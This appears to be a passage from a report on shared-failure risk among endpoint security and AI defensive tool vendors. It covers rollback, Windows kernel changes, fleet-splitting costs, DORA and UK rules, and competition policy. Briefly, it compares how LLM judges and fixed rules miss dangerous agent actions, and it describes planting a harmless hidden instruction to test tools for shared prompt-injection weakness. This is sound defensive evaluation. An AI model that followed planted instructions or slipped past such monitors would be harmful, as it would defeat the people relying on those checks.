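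Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft now releases its endpoint updates more often and separately from the monthly Windows updates, starting with Windows 10 in late May. Improvements can arrive sooner, but organisations that install updates by hand have another package to install.

Automatic rollback helps when a fault gets through anyway. The computer keeps the last version that worked and returns to it after repeated crashes, so technicians don't have to visit each machine as they did in 2024. Cloudflare's recovery in 2025 supports the idea, since restoring an older file brought back most traffic. Rollback needs little storage, but attackers might crash a machine on purpose to bring back a version with a known flaw.

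Rollback also requires a signal that something is wrong, and an AI tool may make bad decisions without crashing. A vendor that changes the instructions for its triage agent could run the old and new versions on the same alerts for a day and compare their decisions before letting the new one close any alerts. That would roughly double the vendor's model costs for the day.

### Moving security software out of the Windows kernel

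Microsoft is also trying to make faults in security software less damaging. In June 2025, *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that selected vendors would get a private preview of a new Windows endpoint security platform the following month. The platform lets vendors build antivirus and endpoint products that run outside the kernel, like ordinary programs. If such a product fails, Windows can usually keep running, and the vendor can send a fix over the internet. To make the switch, each vendor still has to rewrite its agent, test it and move its customers over.

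Microsoft already required vendors to sign their kernel drivers and meet testing standards. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows architecture, told Geller that these safeguards were "not bulletproof". CrowdStrike's outage supports his view, because a flaw in the agent caused no crashes until months after the agent's release.

If security tools move out of the Windows kernel, Windows has to offer them other ways to do what they did there, so vendors would depend on Microsoft for much of the data their products can collect. A flaw in that part of Windows could cut off that data to competing products at the same time, and Microsoft also sells a competing product. Moving out of the kernel therefore reduces the harm from one vendor's bad update but adds an upstream component that all the vendors share.

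A computer may also keep running without a working scanner, as some did during the Defender bug of August 2026.

### Splitting a fleet between two vendors

A buyer can protect itself from a single vendor's outage by running two vendors' products on different computers. A hypothetical hospital group with 20,000 Windows computers is considering moving half the computers in every ward to a second endpoint vendor. This example assumes that each vendor has a 2% yearly chance of an outage that stops its customers' computers for two days. It also assumes that 0.2 percentage points of that chance come from causes that would stop both vendors' products, such as a fault in a shared component, and that the rest comes from independent causes.

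| | One vendor | Two vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | $1,000,000 (at $50 a computer) | $1,200,000 (at $60, with a smaller volume discount) |
| Specialist staff at $150,000 each | $600,000 (four people) | $900,000 (six people) |
| Moving 10,000 computers at $30 each, spread over three years | None | $100,000 |
| Total cost per year | $1,600,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Expected outage per year | 800 computer-days | 800 computer-days |
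| Yearly chance that every computer is down | 2% | About 0.2% |
| Yearly chance that half are down | None | About 3.6% |

The group would pay $600,000 more a year for the same expected amount of outage. In return, the chance of losing every computer at once would fall by 90%, but losing half of them would become more common.

The split pays for itself only if a total outage costs at least $33 million more than two half-outages. If losing half the computers costs $5 million, because staff can share the machines that still work, losing all of them would have to cost more than about $43 million. That is close to the average loss Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500 companies disrupted in 2024, most of which are probably much larger than this group. If the group considers only money, it should probably keep one vendor. It might decide differently if it also counts harm to patients, or the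 strain on nearby hospitals that would have to take its ambulances.

A second vendor also gives attackers a second supplier to compromise. If this adds a 0.5% yearly chance of a break-in that costs $40 million, the expected cost rises by $200,000 a year. A total outage would then have to cost $44 million more than two half-outages to justify splitting between two vendors.

The group could get much of the benefit for less by moving only 1,000 computers, a few in each ward, to the second vendor. At the same prices, with one extra specialist, this would cost about $170,000 more a year. It would pay for itself if those computers saved more than about $9.4 million in a total outage, ignoring the small disruption whenever the second vendor fails. But the plan would work only if those computers could do their job, such as opening patient records, without relying on a server that had also crashed.

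The case for splitting rests mostly on this kind of calculation, and it is strongest for organisations whose failure harms many others. Alexander (2026) reports in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* that European clearing houses, which guarantee that trades go through if a buyer or seller defaults, are under pressure to use more than one cloud vendor. If one stopped operating, the losses would spread well beyond the clearing house itself.

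### Putting fixed rules beside an AI judge

Splitting a fleet between two products doesn't help when both miss the same attack. A company that already uses an LLM judge may gain more from adding fixed rules than from buying another judge, since rules and judges tend to miss different actions.

Yang also compared adding the rules to a panel of three judges with adding a fourth judge. Across the four possible panels, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that a panel had let through, while a fourth judge caught 22, counting an action once for each panel that missed it. Even a crude list of 50 patterns caught nine, though on its own it missed 86% of the dangerous actions. These figures count an action that a judge refers to a human as a miss. If staff catch every referred action, the rules add 31 catches and a fourth judge adds 21, so the rules matter most at companies where nobody has time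 to review referred actions.

The rules cost very little to run, but somebody has to write them and extend them to new kinds of action. They also raise more false alarms. If a company's agents take 20,000 legitimate actions a day and the rules block 1% of them, staff have 200 extra cases a day to check.

### Finding out what products share

Buyers can't avoid a shared model or library they don't know about. In Help Net Security's *A four-week plan to tackle vendor concentration risk* (2026), Guilliano Molaire, founder of Skycloak, explains that a company with 30 vendors may find that many of them run on the same cloud, login service or AI model provider. Molaire's method starts with a list of direct vendors and narrows it to about five points where one failure would stop much of the business.

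Buyers of an AI defensive tool need to ask the vendor which model does each task, which open-source libraries the product runs on, and what happens when the model doesn't respond. Asking takes little effort, but the answers may soon be out of date, so the contract should require the vendor to report changes. Some vendors will also refuse to answer, either to protect trade secrets or because a list of components could help attackers decide which library to compromise.

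A buyer can't tell from the models' names how much their mistakes overlap. Ghanem suggests giving two tools a set of known flaws and measuring how often both miss the same flaw. Ghanem also suggests planting a harmless hidden instruction and seeing whether both tools follow it, to check whether they are open to the same prompt injection. Overlap in training data is harder to test from outside, so Ghanem proposes that developers disclose it. Building a good set of test cases takes skilled staff, but an industry group could build one set for all its members.

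### Preparing to leave a supplier

Open data formats reduce switching costs because a new product can read the old one's records. In the earlier example of a company with 5,000 computers, the company would have chosen the startup's tool if switching had cost less than $200,000 instead of $250,000. But open formats don't remove the cost of retraining analysts or rewriting detection rules.

A company can test its exit plan with what Molaire calls an export drill. For a security product, staff could export a month of records, load them into a different product and check whether the new product detects a few known attacks. This might take two analysts a week each year. The drill is worth doing even if the company never switches, because the company can negotiate better if the vendor knows it could leave.

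Easier switching won't necessarily create variety, though, because buyers may all move to the same product.

A fallback model protects a vendor against the loss of a provider only if the vendor has tested it on the same work. The vendor could send 5% of its alerts to both models all year. If its annual model bill is $200,000, this adds about $10,000 if both models cost the same, plus the time engineers spend maintaining a second set of instructions. In return, the vendor learns where the models disagree and knows that the backup works.

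The best backup depends on which failure the vendor is guarding against. A model from another American lab is enough for a technical fault, but perhaps not for an order from the US government. An open model on the vendor's own computers would keep working in both cases, though it may be less capable, and the vendor has to pay for hardware it rarely uses fully.

### Why buyers have too little reason to act

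Suppose 500 firms use vendor A and 100 use vendor B. Each vendor has a 1% chance of an outage each year. Help is scarce when many firms are down, so each firm loses $1,000 for every firm affected. A new buyer would save $6,000 a year by choosing A.

An outage would cost the buyer $501,000 with A and $101,000 with B. At a 1% chance of an outage each year, A's extra risk costs the buyer an average of $4,000 a year, but the buyer is still $2,000 better off with A. Joining A also makes an outage worse for its 500 existing customers, costing them an average of $5,000 a year in total. Joining B would cost its 100 customers only $1,000. Choosing A therefore costs other firms $4,000 a year more than choosing B, leaving everyone together $2,000 worse off.

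Real buyers probably consider even less of the risk than this hypothetical buyer, because they rarely know who else depends on a supplier and security chiefs get less blame when a failure affects everyone. Suppliers have limited reason to fix the problem if most customers stay after a failure. Insurers could give buyers a reason to care by charging higher premiums to firms that share a supplier, but those premiums would reflect only insured losses.

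Financial regulators have begun to describe the problem in similar terms. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* that when the same providers serve thousands of firms, one failure can spread across the financial system. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports European Central Bank research that found the same AI technology could expose institutions to shared risks even if they use it for different tasks. A bank that uses a model to score loans has little reason to check whether another bank uses the same model to detect fraud.

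### What EU law requires of financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It also covers their suppliers of information and communications technology (ICT), including suppliers of AI defensive tools.

The law already requires these firms to adopt several of the purchasing remedies above. Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already has similar contracts with that supplier, according to Springlex's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022). Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* sets out that the firm also needs an exit strategy. ICT contracts must provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format, according to the text on EUR-Lex,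 the EU's legal database. For critical functions, the supplier must also keep providing the service during a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere.

These rules improve each firm's own position, but all banks could follow them and still choose the same vendor. DORA addresses that risk by letting the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and financial markets, designate "critical" suppliers and oversee them directly. The authorities began by collecting data from the registers that each financial firm keeps of its ICT contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). This data lets them see patterns across the market that no single buyer could see.

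The criteria for designation include how much harm a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, and how hard it would be to replace the supplier. Indirect reliance through subcontractors also counts. If ten banks used ten security vendors that all ran on one company's model, supervisors could consider all ten banks when assessing that company, provided the tools supported critical or important functions.

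In November 2025 the authorities named 19 critical providers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data centre, network and financial technology companies. It does not list specialist security vendors as a category. Microsoft and Google Cloud are on the list, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*, and both also sell security products.

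European regulators have not designated OpenAI or Anthropic under DORA. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. A supplier can apply for designation, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

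Supervisors can demand information from a critical provider, inspect it, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. They must also assess whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere. Their capacity looks modest. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of supervisors at about 30, or fewer than two for each provider. PwC Legal reported in July 2026 that the authorities had not yet taken enforcement action against any of the 19 critical providers. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies. DORA tries to address this by requiring critical providers from outside the EU to have a subsidiary there.

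The law still partly affects undesignated AI vendors through their customers. In July 2026 the authorities issued a statement on cyber risks from the most advanced AI models, and the insurance authority published a summary (EIOPA, 2026). Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) tells ICT suppliers to expect closer scrutiny of their security and subcontractors as a result. The authorities have also begun asking the critical providers how they identify and reduce such risks, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*.

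Many failures would still occur even with perfect oversight of suppliers. Third parties caused about a third of the ICT failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The law is also better suited to outages than to shared blind spots, because a register can show that twenty banks use one model but not which attacks that model misses.

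### What UK law covers

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties" in finance, which has applied to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle since 13 July 2026. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026) reports a Treasury finding that two-thirds of British firms rely on these four companies' clouds. According to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*, the companies must follow six fundamental rules and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* states that oversight covers only their systemic services to finance and that the Treasury may add other providers.

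The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would reach beyond finance, but it is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would require digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. They would then have to tell the customers who were likely affected.

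This would help most when a supplier is compromised, because a warning lets customers search for intruders. The duty also covers serious security incidents that haven't interrupted a service, such as SolarWinds's hidden back door, but a supplier can't report a compromise it hasn't noticed.

| Rules | State in early December 2026 | Specialist security vendors | AI model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
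| DORA | In force | Bound through customers' contracts; not a category on the critical list | OpenAI and Anthropic not on the critical list |
| UK critical third parties | In force, with four cloud and technology companies | None designated | No specialist developer designated |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament | Probably covered if they run a customer's security as a managed service | Depends on whether they count as one of the regulated kinds of provider |

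The government has added to the bill as it has gone through Parliament. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a possible power to ban essential services from buying from risky vendors. A ban could remove a dangerous supplier but also leave buyers with fewer alternatives. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an October amendment aimed to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen.

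Parliament has been less willing to tackle dependence itself. In June the Commons voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). A House of Lords committee argued in November that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill falls short and that ministers should widen the scope of cyber regulation (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

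### Competition policy on bundles and acquisitions

Competition authorities can act before a few suppliers dominate. They can challenge a bundle that makes rivals' products look like a waste of money, as Microsoft's free upgrades did for US agencies, or require a large vendor to let competitors' tools read its data. But some buyers would lose a real discount, or a product that works better because its parts were designed together.

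In October 2026, the EU was planning to name Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on very large platforms, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). The decision was still a draft. It concerned cloud services, so any effect on security bundles would be indirect.

A merger review based on market shares may show little change from a deal like CrowdStrike's purchase of Zscaler, which regulators have yet to approve. A regulator concerned about shared failure would also ask how many hospitals, banks or utilities would come to rely on the merged company for two layers of defence. It could then approve the deal on condition that the two products keep separate update systems and login credentials, so that one fault or break-in is less likely to disable both. The merged company would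 then lose some of the savings and integration that justified the deal.

Blocking acquisitions outright could discourage investment in startups. It also wouldn't affect concentration among model providers, which has grown even though buyers were free to choose others.
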